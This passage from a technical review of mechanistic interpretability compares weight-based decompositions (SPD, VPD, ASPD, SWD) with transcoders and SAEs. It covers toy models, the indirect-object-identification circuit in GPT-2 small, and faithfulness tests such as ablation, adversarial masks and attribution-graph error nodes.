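Both studies relied partly on the researchers' own knowledge. Someone has to group SPD's subcomponents when a mechanism has rank above one or spans several layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues did this by eye, since the right groups were obvious in models they understood. In some of the APD runs, Braun and colleagues also trained the selected components to match some of the network's hidden activations, because components can otherwise produce the right output through a different computation. This is a legitimate fix, but it means that matching outputs was not always enough for APD to find the mechanism, even in a toy model.

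Bushnaq and colleagues compare SPD with APD on these models, but not with an SAE or a transcoder. The omission matters little for the basic superposition model. Its hidden vector is a sparse sum of the columns w_i, which is the structure an SAE is designed to find, so SPD and an SAE should find the same five directions.

The version with the identity matrix would separate them better. In a small example, the five columns w_i have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and the added layer copies the hidden vector unchanged. A sparse transcoder fitted to this layer can use five latents, each reading and writing one w_i. When one input is on, a single latent rebuilds the vector exactly. But like the pair of latents for the layer y = x, the five matrices w_i w_iᵀ add up to too much, here 2.5 times the identity. Shrinking each to 0.4 of its size corrects the sum, but then one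 piece alone produces only 40 percent of the vector, so the other four can no longer be removed. SPD's requirements favor two pieces, one for each dimension of the plane, which are both needed whenever any input is on. The transcoder's answer is sparser, but it splits the layer into five mechanisms even though the layer does the same thing to every input.

Scoring both programs on the compressed-computation model would also be informative. If Chughtai and Bushnaq are right about by-products, a dictionary trained on the model's neurons should contain latents for variation that has no effect on the next matrix's output.

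Success on toy models is also weaker evidence about real networks than the certainty of the answer suggests. The toy tasks consist of separate functions that rarely operate together, so the expected answer already has the properties that APD and SPD look for. A real model might have mechanisms that are always active or can't be separated, and the toy models don't test whether a method handles either case. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find five columns in a two-dimensional plane is unlikely to work on a language model.

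Tracr and InterpBench provide test cases between toy models and language models. Tracr compiles a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained so that chosen parts carry out a chosen circuit. These networks can implement algorithms of several steps, with little doubt about what the correct explanation is, and both weight-space and activation-space methods could be tested on them on equal terms. The papers that introduced APD, SPD, ASPD and SWD report no results on Tracr or InterpBench networks. A compiled network may be tidier than a trained one, so a method's failure there would again be stronger evidence than its success.

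### A two-step circuit in a small transformer

At each token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that token and the ones before it. The better a token's key matches the query, the more the head attends to that token, meaning it copies more of the token's value vector. The weight matrices Q, K and V produce the queries, keys and values, and a fourth matrix, O, writes the result back to the residual stream.

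An induction head continues a repeated pattern by using attention to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* tests SPD on a model trained only to do this. The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, a 16-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 128 tokens. In every 64-token sequence, a special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end. The model has to predict the target, which is the token that followed the first marker.

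The model needs two steps to do this. In the first layer, the target attends to the marker just before it and picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token with that information and copies its identity. The researchers therefore know which matrix should matter at which token.

| Matrix | Token where it should matter | Distinct subcomponents found | Average number active at that token |
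|---|---|---|---|
| Q, first layer | Target | 1 | 1.00 |
| K, first layer | First marker | 1 | 1.00 |
| V, first layer | First marker | 1 | 1.00 |
| Q, second layer | Final marker | 1 | 1.00 |
| K, second layer | Target | 1 | 1.00 |
| V, second layer | Target | 11 | 5.05 |

SPD had 100 subcomponents available per matrix and used 16 in all. Nearly all their activity is where the two-step account implies it should be, though the first-layer key subcomponent is also active at about 18 percent of the remaining positions. A follow-up experiment showed that this subcomponent makes a token's key match the position of the next token. Removing position information from the target's query reduced the target's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09.

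The match leaves two questions unresolved. The expected circuit specifies which tokens attend to which, but not how many pieces the second value matrix should have. The paper explains the 11 pieces by arguing that one direction is too few to keep 128 possible targets apart. That is plausible, but nobody had derived the number beforehand, so it can't count as a match or a mismatch. The other question concerns attention. With only the important subcomponents running, the model's predictions stayed within a KL divergence of 0.0001 of the original, and second-layer attention within 0.002, but first-layer attention differed by 0.385. If that figure averages over all positions, the difference may be harmless, because only the target's attention affects the answer and training left the other tokens free to attend anywhere. Even so, a decomposition can reproduce the output almost perfectly and still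 misdescribe what a layer does on most tokens.

The paper compares SPD only with a pruning procedure based on singular value decomposition, which repeatedly removes whichever piece of any matrix does the least harm when removed, until the output changes too much. SPD needed fewer pieces. An SAE trained on the same 16-dimensional residual stream would have taken very little work to add.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

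The same paper also applies SPD to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. It uses two sentences that the model completes correctly, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents in the whole model. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were active only on the athletes' names: one on "obe", one on "Bryant" and one on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original weights made the correct sport much less probable.

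The published answer is disputed, which makes this result hard to score. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues suggested that such facts are stored closer to the middle of the network, but Hase and colleagues later showed that one can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. The SPD result agrees with the later work, and the paper also reports that setting the entire output of the most editable MLP layer to zero did not destroy the model's answer. When a decomposition disagrees with a published circuit, either may be wrong, and it takes a separate experiment like this one to decide.

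Using only two sentences also exposed a way parameter decomposition can fail. A large model needs only a small fraction of its weights for two sentences, so training can build a new shortcut from the rest. A few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf", and the importance of every other subcomponent could then drop to zero. The outputs would match and the subcomponents would still sum to the weights, but the circuit would not be one the original model uses. The paper's remedy is to replace a random subset of layers at each training step, leaving the others intact, so that no shortcut can depend on a particular layer being replaced. Training on more text also helps, because a shortcut that writes "golf" would make the outputs wrong on other text. A known-circuit test on a single narrow task needs a check for such shortcuts, because they can also look like small, clean circuits.

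### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a real language model performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads it uses to do this. The steps, in rough order, are as follows.

1. Previous-token heads mark "went" as the word that comes after "John".
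2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went". Both register that John has been mentioned before.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read that signal and steer later heads away from John.
4. Name-mover heads at "to" therefore attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Negative name movers push the other way.

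Backup name mover heads take over if someone disables the ordinary ones. The circuit is described at the level of heads, so we know what each head does but not which of its weights are responsible.

Cao and colleagues used ASPD to look inside the heads. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components per matrix and 442,368 in total. They trained the decomposition on 2 billion tokens of web text and gave it no information about the circuit. They then examined one head from each class, using only the sentence above. The table gives their descriptions of five of the six heads. It omits the negative name mover, head 11.10, which looked much like the name mover. "Head 8.6" means head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero.

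| Head and published role | Who attends to whom | Query and key components respond to | Output components respond to, or promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11, previous token | "went" to the first "John" | Tokens after a name; names | Tokens after a name |
| 3.0, duplicate token | Second "John" to the first | "John"; "John" | Repeated names and tokens |
| 5.5, induction | Second "John" to "went" | Names; tokens after a name | Repeated sequences |
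| 8.6, S-inhibition | Final "to" to the second "John" | Prepositions; names and pronouns, more strongly when repeated | Female pronouns; male pronouns; an upcoming name |
| 9.6, name mover | Final "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs tied to a person; names | Female names up, male names down |

The connections between components in different heads also roughly match the published map. Of all the output components of heads 3.0 and 5.5, those for repeated names and induction are among the top four contributors to the value components that matter in head 8.6. The outputs of head 8.6 then feed the query components of the name mover.

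The most direct causal evidence comes from head 8.6. Cao and colleagues subtracted one query component (prepositions) and one key component (repeated names and pronouns) from the head's weights and recomputed its attention. Attention from "to" to the second "John" fell substantially, which shows that these two components drive this head's attention. They don't report how the edit changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", so we don't know how much the final answer depends on the two components.

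They also tested some of the labels on inputs other than the IOI sentence. For induction, they fed the model 60 random tokens followed by the same 60 tokens and compared each component's activity on the two copies. The supposed induction component ranked fifth among those that take at least a quarter of their input from head 5.5. In similar tests, the duplicate-token component of head 3.0 ranked first among the components of its head for repeated tokens and second for repeated names. These are the strongest parts of the case study because random tokens are unrelated to the IOI sentence.

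Other parts of the account were coarse. Head 5.5 has a component for "token after a name" but none for "token after John". The name mover has no component for "Mary". Its strongest value component responds to women in general, promoting female names and suppressing male ones. That would explain a choice between Mary and John but not between Mary and Anna, so a sentence with two women's names would be an easy next test. Cao and colleagues suggest that more components per matrix might reveal finer distinctions. They also found many components for "token after a name", only a few of which mattered, and they don't know whether this is feature splitting or a real distinction they missed.

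ASPD was trained without information about the circuit, but Cao and colleagues used the published map to choose each head and pair of tokens to analyze. They then looked for the components that contributed most there. With about 32 active components in each matrix, there are roughly a thousand pairs for a given query token and key token, and one of them is always the strongest. A label such as "names" is also likely to turn up in a sentence about names. A stricter test would rank the connections in all 144 heads over many IOI sentences, without the map, and count how many of the published heads ranked highest. It would also delete randomly chosen pairs of active components for comparison. The study shows that ASPD's parts are compatible with the known circuit and add detail to it, but not that someone without the map would have found the circuit.

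One result doesn't fit the published circuit. The output component of head 8.6 with the largest estimated effect on the answer promotes female pronouns, but it contributes little to the queries of the name mover or the negative name mover. The estimate may be poor, or the component may act by a route that the circuit leaves out. A score based only on overlap with the published circuit would count the component as an error in either case.

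### Comparing circuit size across methods

Cao and colleagues analyzed IOI with ASPD alone, and their descriptions don't yield a number that can be compared with an SAE's or a transcoder's. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is designed to compare methods on shared tasks, but neither the ASPD paper nor the SWD paper reports a score on it. Yan and colleagues note that recent evaluations tend to rely more on causal tests on held-out examples than on overlap with a single presumed circuit, because circuits vary with the kind of ablation, the metric and the size of the parts.

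Yan and colleagues' own comparison is of this causal kind, and it is the nearest thing to a common score. It includes IOI and three other tasks with published data: choosing a later year than the one given (greater-than), completing the documentation of a Python function (docstring), and choosing "he" or "she" (gendered pronoun). For each method they estimated how much every part raises the margin of the right answer over wrong ones, ranked the parts on training examples, and evaluated the top k on test examples. Writing Q for the average margin, they compute

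sufficiency = Q(only the top k kept) / Q(all parts kept)

necessity drop = Q(all parts kept) − Q(the top k removed)

"Removed" means fixed at its average value. The smaller the circuit that reaches a given sufficiency or necessity drop, the better the method scores.

With a single MLP matrix of GPT-2 small replaced, SWD reached the same levels with far fewer active edges than transcoders or the modified VPD on all four tasks, and usually with fewer parts. It kept the advantage when removed parts were set to zero instead. In one such comparison, on greater-than, SWD needed 12,303 edges and a transcoder needed 184,320. The transcoder used 15 times as many edges but only about three times as many parts, since its circuit has 48 latents with 3,840 edges each, while the SWD circuit has about 16 parts with 768 edges each on average. The comparison also used a sparser version of SWD that imitated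 the model less well than the transcoder did, outside the matching rule used for the main results.

The choice of matrix is a bigger problem for reading these results as a recovery of IOI. The matrix belongs to the MLP in layer 8, but the published circuit consists of attention heads, all of which were left unchanged. The experiment therefore measures how compactly each method describes one MLP's contribution to the task. High sufficiency is easy to achieve in this setup. In a version of SWD fitted without any text, three parts were enough to keep 96 percent of the docstring margin, which may mean only that this matrix does little for docstrings. The necessity drop is more informative because it shows whether the parts made any difference.

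More studies should copy Yan and colleagues' control, an exact decomposition along randomly chosen directions. They ran the same circuit search on its 768 parts, and the resulting circuits needed many more edges than SWD's, as one would expect from dense vectors. But the circuits were competitive with SWD's in number of parts on IOI, and at low levels of necessity on docstring. Since nobody would claim that random directions are the model's mechanisms, a small number of parts on those tasks is not evidence that a method has found the mechanisms.

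The ranking was less clear when Yan and colleagues let a transcoder replace the whole MLP, as it normally does. SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity drop, but the transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and of the number of parts. This experiment is more relevant to choosing between the methods because it is closer to how people use them, and neither was clearly better. SWD again needed fewer edges on single matrices in the larger Qwen models, up to 27 billion parameters, but in the largest model the modified VPD and the wider of two transcoders did not meet the matching rule.

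They also took the two highest-ranked parts in each of three layers of the SWD circuit for greater-than and had a language model label what each part responds to, based on the passages that activated it most. Four of the six labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits a task about years. But the labels rest on a sample of 2,048 tokens, and most of the quoted passages are about lobsters, with the label "Numeric/year" coming from the dates when zoologists named the species.

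Only one of the experiments gave SWD access to the attention weights that IOI depends on. In it, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 weight matrices in GPT-2's transformer blocks (counting Q, K and V as one) and compared the result with a model trained from the start to have few nonzero weights. SWD's circuits passed on all four tasks. Removing the sparse model's circuits had almost no effect on IOI and docstring, or an effect in the wrong direction. But the search in the sparse model could choose only MLP channels, so it could not have found a circuit built from attention heads, however good the model's parts were.

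## Testing faithfulness: reconstruction, sparsity and ablation

For most of what a language model does, there is no known circuit to compare a decomposition with, so faithfulness tests use the model's own output as the standard. A decomposition implies that only some parts matter on a given input, and researchers can check this in two ways. The keep-only test runs the model with just the supposedly needed parts and measures how much worse its predictions become. The any-combination test removes the supposedly unneeded parts in many combinations, fully or partly, and checks that the predictions stay the same. Researchers have run the keep-only test on methods from both programs, but they have run the any-combination test almost entirely on parameter decompositions.

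### Keeping only the active parts

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a keep-only test when they compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs of their small model. At every sparsity, VPD raised the next-token loss less than PLTs and CLTs with standard training did. It no longer did better at every sparsity when the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions.

The training objective explains at least part of VPD's original lead, so these results give someone who only needs a sparse stand-in for a model's MLPs little reason to prefer VPD. However, the retrained transcoders overfitted to their own training protocol, and VPD was more robust when the test protocol changed. That robustness matters more for faithfulness, because a transcoder that works well only alongside particular other replacements has learned something besides its own MLP's function.

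VPD also decomposes the attention matrices, so the researchers could run the keep-only test on the whole model. The table gives the loss per token in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

| Parts present | Next-token loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each subcomponent at a random size between its causal importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
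| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the model can do without the remainder, because the subcomponents together add up to almost the original weights, however good or bad each one is. The gap between 2.72 and 2.94 is more informative because it measures the combined contribution of the subcomponents with zero importance, which would be zero in a perfect decomposition. A rise of 0.22 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 80 percent of its former probability, on a geometric average. Random masks do less harm because they leave a zero-importance subcomponent at half its size on average.

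Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original model's training compute that it needed to reach the same loss as the decomposition. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8 percent of its training compute, so a decomposition with that loss recovers 11.8 percent. This conversion is useful because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly near the end, so a 0.2-nat rise in loss can equal the improvement from most of the training run. The slow fall near the end also makes the measure very sensitive at the top of the scale, where a 0.01-nat rise lowers the score by almost 18 percentage points.

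The only published figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found for comparison is 10 percent, for a single layer of GPT-4 replaced by an SAE with 16 million latents. VPD's 8 to 27 percent for a whole model looks better, but the two are only loosely comparable, for reasons that point in different directions:

- The 27 percent comes from random masks, which leave much of the unneeded machinery in place. An SAE run uses only active latents, so the matching range for VPD is 8 to 12 percent.
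- VPD had the harder job, because it replaced 24 matrices and the SAE replaced the activations at one layer.
- The percentages depend on the shape of each model's training curve. The small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or roughly 780 per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Its curve was probably very flat by the end, so a small rise in loss costs it a large share of compute.
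- Ten percent of GPT-4's training compute still produces a far more capable model than the whole of the small model's training.

The keep-only test is also easy to game. VPD's training loss doesn't include it, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding it would make near-perfect scores trivial to achieve without capturing any more of the model's computation. Methods that do train on it, such as transcoders trained on final predictions, can therefore score well without being faithful to that computation.

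### A lookup table that passes the keep-only test

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of what can go wrong. Suppose someone invents, for every training text x, a low-rank component θ_x that makes the network produce the right output on x. Each θ_x has causal importance 1 on x and 0 on every other text. One more component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the others, has importance 0 everywhere. The components add up to the original weights, only one is active at a time, and the keep-only test gives a perfect score on the training texts. But the decomposition is a list of memorized answers, and someone could build it without looking inside the network.

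A layer with a single weight shows how the any-combination test exposes this. Suppose the layer is y = wx with w = 1, and each of three training inputs has its own component of size 1. The components add up to 3, so the leftover component is −2. If the first input is x = 5, only component 1 is supposed to matter, so the output should be 5 whichever other components are present.

| Present besides component 1 | Total weight | Output |
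|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 |
| Component 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Components 2 and 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Leftover | −1 | −5 |
| Component 2 and leftover | 0 | 0 |
| Components 2 and 3 and leftover | 1 | 5 |

The output is right only in the first and last rows. The first row is the keep-only test, and the last is the check that the components sum to the weights. A decomposition can therefore pass both and still give the wrong output in every row between them.

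Running the keep-only test on new texts would also detect a literal lookup table, since a new text has no component of its own. But it would not detect a milder version, with one component for each narrow kind of text, if the new texts were of the same kinds. The any-combination test also detects the milder version, because components for other kinds of text would interfere when present.

The main reason for demanding so much is that researchers explain a model one input at a time and want the explanations to add up. If the set of components S₁ explains the output on x₁ and the set S₂ explains the output on x₂, then the two sets together should still give the right output on both:

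f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

In the one-weight example, combining the explanations of the first two inputs doubles the output for both. A researcher who had explained every input correctly would still not have a correct account of the layer.

The any-combination test also exposes components that cancel. If one component pushes the output up and another pushes it down by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so a method can pass the keep-only test while labeling both unneeded. Removing just one changes the output, so both count as needed under the stricter any-combination test.

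### Random and adversarial masks

VPD samples the possible combinations with random and adversarial masks. Both kinds set the size of each subcomponent to

m = g + (1 − g) r

where g is its causal importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. A random mask draws every r independently, while an adversarial mask adjusts the values of r step by step to do the most damage.

Random masks can miss much of the possible damage because small errors average out. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded parts each shift a token's score by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. With random masks, the total shift is typically about 0.3. An adversary that keeps only the upward shifts changes the score by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained a decomposition without adversarial masks, an attack could make its predictions worse than random.

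Their main decomposition, which they trained against adversarial masks, withstands short attacks but not long ones. They attacked it on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using the same values of r for every text.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still isn't entirely nonsensical. At the other extreme, a divergence of 40.2 nats is much worse than a uniform guess over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, which would diverge from the original predictions by at most 10.8 nats. The divergence is this large because the attacked model gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original model. The attack changes only subcomponents that VPD marks as at least partly unneeded.

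The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so none of these figures is the worst case. The figure of 0.83 depends on stopping after 20 steps, so a comparison between two decompositions would need the same attack on both. This decomposition fails the strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires every subset containing the needed parts to be sufficient. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it is less robust than they would like and expect a better adversarial search during training to help.

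### Small circuits that break under attack

The same problem affects circuits for single predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues gave their model the text "< u , v", after which it predicts ">" with probability 0.547. They held the subcomponents fixed and searched for a small set that makes this prediction. The circuit they found had 14 subcomponents when the set only had to be sufficient on its own, and 158 when it also had to withstand random and adversarial masks on everything outside it.

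The 14-part circuit is easy to read. Information about the opening bracket passes through the MLP in layer 0 and the attention in layer 2, and then through the MLPs in layers 2 and 3, which promote ">". Part of this is certainly right, because removing two of the circuit's MLP subcomponents from the original model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. But the circuit failed completely under adversarial masks.

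An ordinary ablation suggests that the small circuit leaves out something the model needs. The large circuit, which has 158 parts, includes five output subcomponents from the attention in layer 1, but the path the researchers trace through the small circuit has no step in that attention layer. Removing the five subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. When the researchers removed them from the large circuit and ran only the rest of that circuit, the probability stayed at about 1, so the five would have appeared unneeded in a keep-only test. When they were removed and adversarial masks were applied to the rest of the model, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

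A second example has more complete figures. For "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586.

| Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only these parts | With random masks on the rest | With adversarial masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, chosen for sufficiency alone | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, chosen under random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

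Both circuits give the right answer a higher probability than the full model does. The search rewarded a high probability for that answer, so it could drop parts that favor other answers, and the six-part circuit has few of the pathways that lower the model's confidence. That circuit also worked on "The lady lost", so testing similar prompts would not have revealed the problem. Choosing parts under random masks alone didn't help much, because the resulting 14-part circuit also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

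Much earlier work judges circuits mainly by whether they are sufficient for a task, and Bushnaq and colleagues believe that a large fraction of it has the same flaw. The warning is fair, but an adversarial failure on one prompt is weaker evidence than a failure on the batch of 128 texts, because the attack can exploit accidents of that prompt instead of having to find masks that do damage across all the texts. The ordinary ablation of layer 1 is more convincing, because it shows without an adversary that parts missing from the traced path matter.

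### How much robustness to demand

Requiring complete robustness would rule out some good decompositions. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. Their contributions have different signs and mostly cancel. An unrestricted adversary can remove only the contributions with one sign, as in the example with 10,000 parts, and so could change the network's output even if the decomposition had found every circuit correctly.

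Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalize systematic flaws, where a mask does damage across many inputs, but not this kind of noise, so their evaluation uses the same mask values for every text in a batch. They also suggest a practical standard of robustness to ablations that people might actually perform, such as removing the subcomponents that matter only on biology texts. The model should then behave as before on other texts, and a mask chosen for this purpose is very unlikely to match the noise on any one of them. On this view, a description that ignores the inactive circuits is slightly unfaithful but worth having because it is much shorter.

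Another reason not to insist on complete robustness is that VPD attacks rank-one subcomponents separately, even when several belong to one larger mechanism. The adversary can then split up a group that nobody would split in practice.

These arguments justify tolerating some damage, but probably not all of the damage in the table of attacks. A divergence of 40 nats across 128 different texts is hard to attribute to noise specific to particular inputs. One could test this directly by finding the adversarial masks on one batch of texts and applying them to another. The damage should mostly disappear on the new texts if it comes from noise, and remain if it comes from a systematic flaw.

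*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) gives some idea of how common the noise is. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and fitted a transcoder to its MLP. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get about 331 million virtual weights. Each gives the direct effect of one unit on another, where a unit is an input token, a position, a transcoder latent or a predicted token. The virtual weights all pass through a residual stream only 256 entries wide, so training can't set them all independently, and some come out large by accident.

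For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any predicted token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh it, so it has little effect on the prediction, but any effect it does have makes the prediction worse.

The researchers scored each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, which they estimated as

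½ E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, p gives the model's predicted probabilities, and the average is over text. This approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Interference weights are the ones that are ineffective or harmful.

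Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Almost all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, while those with middling effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. A weight's size poorly predicted both how large its effect was and whether it was helpful.

These results support the premise that a trained network has many connections that barely matter. They don't settle how much robustness to demand, because removing all the weak weights at once tests only one combination, and an adversary that could choose which ones to remove might do far more damage. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers also expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find, since those components communicate through the same residual stream. If they are right, decomposing weights doesn't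 avoid the problem.

Whether a faithful explanation should include the harmful weights depends on its purpose. People who want to predict everything a model does, including its mistakes, have to count these weights as part of the mechanism, but those who want to know what the model has learned would rather leave them out. The two groups would disagree about the right answer to an adversarial test even if they knew everything about the network.

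### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Activation-space researchers have their own checks, mostly for attribution graphs. An attribution graph explains one prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder latents and the predicted token, and each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. Since a transcoder never rebuilds the MLP outputs exactly, the graph also has an error node for each layer and token position to add back the missing part. Researchers can't interpret error nodes, so the share of influence that passes through them measures how much of the prediction remains unexplained.

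Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) report this for CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared four rules for choosing which latents are active, using two scores introduced by Ameisen and colleagues (2025). The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the prediction. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes.

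To compute the replacement score, take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights so that those entering each node sum to 1. If the matrix Â holds the scaled weights, then

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. The replacement score is the sum of the entries of B that run from the input tokens to the predicted token.

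| Rule for choosing latents | Active latents per token, all layers | Variance of MLP outputs left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The two scores differ so much because errors accumulate along a path. If 90 percent of each node's input comes from tokens and latents, then only 59 percent (0.9⁵) of the influence can be traced back five steps without reaching an error node. About 40 percent of the influence on an average prediction therefore comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The figures come from 100 prompts on which the model predicted the correct token, so they don't measure how well the graphs explain its mistakes.

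Using more active latents also raises the scores. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. These scores therefore give a fair comparison of two transcoders only when both are equally sparse.

A more basic limitation is that error nodes capture only reconstruction failures. A dictionary of memorized answers would score 1 on both measures if it rebuilt every MLP output perfectly, because it would need no error nodes. The scores are therefore a finer version of the keep-only test and share its weakness.

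A CLT can reconstruct a model's MLP outputs accurately while skipping steps in the model's computation. Suppose that a model recognizes a city in an early layer, and a much later MLP turns the city into its country. A CLT latent that reads the city early can write the country directly into its reconstruction of the later MLP's output. The error is small, but the graph is missing a step. Training encourages this because one early latent can serve many later layers. When Zhuo and colleagues let their CLT distribute latents freely across layers, the last layer had an average of 0.9 active latents per token, compared with 10 under the fixed allocation, and latents from earlier layers supplied part of its output. This shows that a good score doesn't rule out skipped steps. It doesn't prove that the CLT skips them, since a model may really write the same information in several layers.

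### Perturbing the original model

Perturbation tests can detect a missing step, because they compare the graph with what happens in the original model. They work as follows.

1. Choose a latent in the graph and use its outgoing edges to predict which later latents and which tokens will change if it becomes weaker or stronger.
2. Run the original model, and add or subtract the latent's direction at the layers where it writes.
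3. Compare the measured changes with the predictions.

In the city example, one would remove the city's direction from the residual stream halfway through the model. The original model would then no longer produce the country, but the CLT's account implies that the output should not change, because its latent had already read the city in an earlier layer.

The size of the perturbation matters because edges describe linear effects around one particular run of the model, and large changes can trigger nonlinear ones. Attention is a common cause of this problem. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its inputs have almost no effect, so a gradient-based edge can be close to zero even though removing the input would redirect the head completely. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this limitation for their own graphs, which also use gradients. A mismatch may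 therefore come from the method of drawing edges rather than from the parts themselves.

Perturbation tests are also better at confirming the parts in a graph than at finding the ones it leaves out. Someone who perturbed only the 14 parts of the bracket circuit would have found that the main ones matter and might have stopped there. The problem appeared when the researchers removed parts that weren't on the traced path. A perturbation test would be more informative if it also perturbed a random sample of the active latents that the graph omits. Zhuo and colleagues evaluate their graphs by the two scores and don't report perturbation tests, so their results are evidence that CLTs cover more of the computation at a given sparsity, but not that the graphs describe it correctly.

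### What to put in place of a removed part

Researchers remove an activation by replacing it with another value. The simplest choice is zero, but they can also use the activation's average over many texts or its value on a different input, and the choice can reverse the result. If a part has an activation of 10 on every token, replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the part seems unneeded. Replacing it with zero shifts everything downstream and may ruin the output. Using the average tests whether the part carries information that varies between inputs, while using zero tests whether the model relies on the part being there at all.

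Whether ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its mean matters a great deal for latents and subcomponents that are active on almost every token, but less for sparse latents. A latent with an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand, and zero on the rest, has a mean of 0.01, so the two replacements are nearly the same.

VPD only partly avoids the choice of baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues say that it avoids the choice because it removes parameters and leaves activations alone, but scaling a subcomponent U Vᵀ by a factor m has the same effect on the layer as scaling its activation Vᵀx by m. Removing the subcomponent therefore amounts to setting that activation to a baseline of zero. There is a good reason to use zero, since a missing weight contributes nothing.

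In the bracket example, it matters whether a subcomponent is removed or replaced with its average. One output subcomponent of the attention in layer 3 behaves like a constant term, and removing it essentially destroys the prediction. The researchers think it sets the typical size of later activations and plays no sophisticated role. When they kept it and removed the circuit's other attention outputs in that layer, the probability of ">" fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Replacing this subcomponent with its average would probably have done little harm, so a study that used averages might have left it out of the circuit.

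Neither baseline is correct for every purpose, so a comparison between methods should use both, as Yan and colleagues did in some of their circuit comparisons.

### An adversarial test for transcoders

None of the head-to-head studies reports an attack on a transcoder like the one on VPD. The closest thing to one is the version of PD Transcoder that Cao and colleagues trained with random masks. VPD partly failed under attack, but there is no transcoder score to compare with its result.

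This is partly because the test doesn't transfer directly. An inactive transcoder latent has an activation of exactly zero, so shrinking it changes nothing, and any transcoder would pass the test if it were applied unchanged. Switching inactive latents on would make the test harder to pass, but it would also change the transcoder, whose encoder is supposed to keep them off.

Attribution graphs allow a fairer version of this test. Researchers usually simplify a graph by dropping active latents that seem to have little influence on the prediction. An adversary could scale each dropped latent and error node anywhere between zero and its full value, searching for the most damaging combination. This closely matches the attack on the 14-part bracket circuit, and researchers could run both attacks on the same prompts in the same model. Both would need the same number of search steps and should include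 some runs that share one set of masks across many prompts, so that neither method fails just because of noise.

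## Testing whether the parts are interpretable and stable

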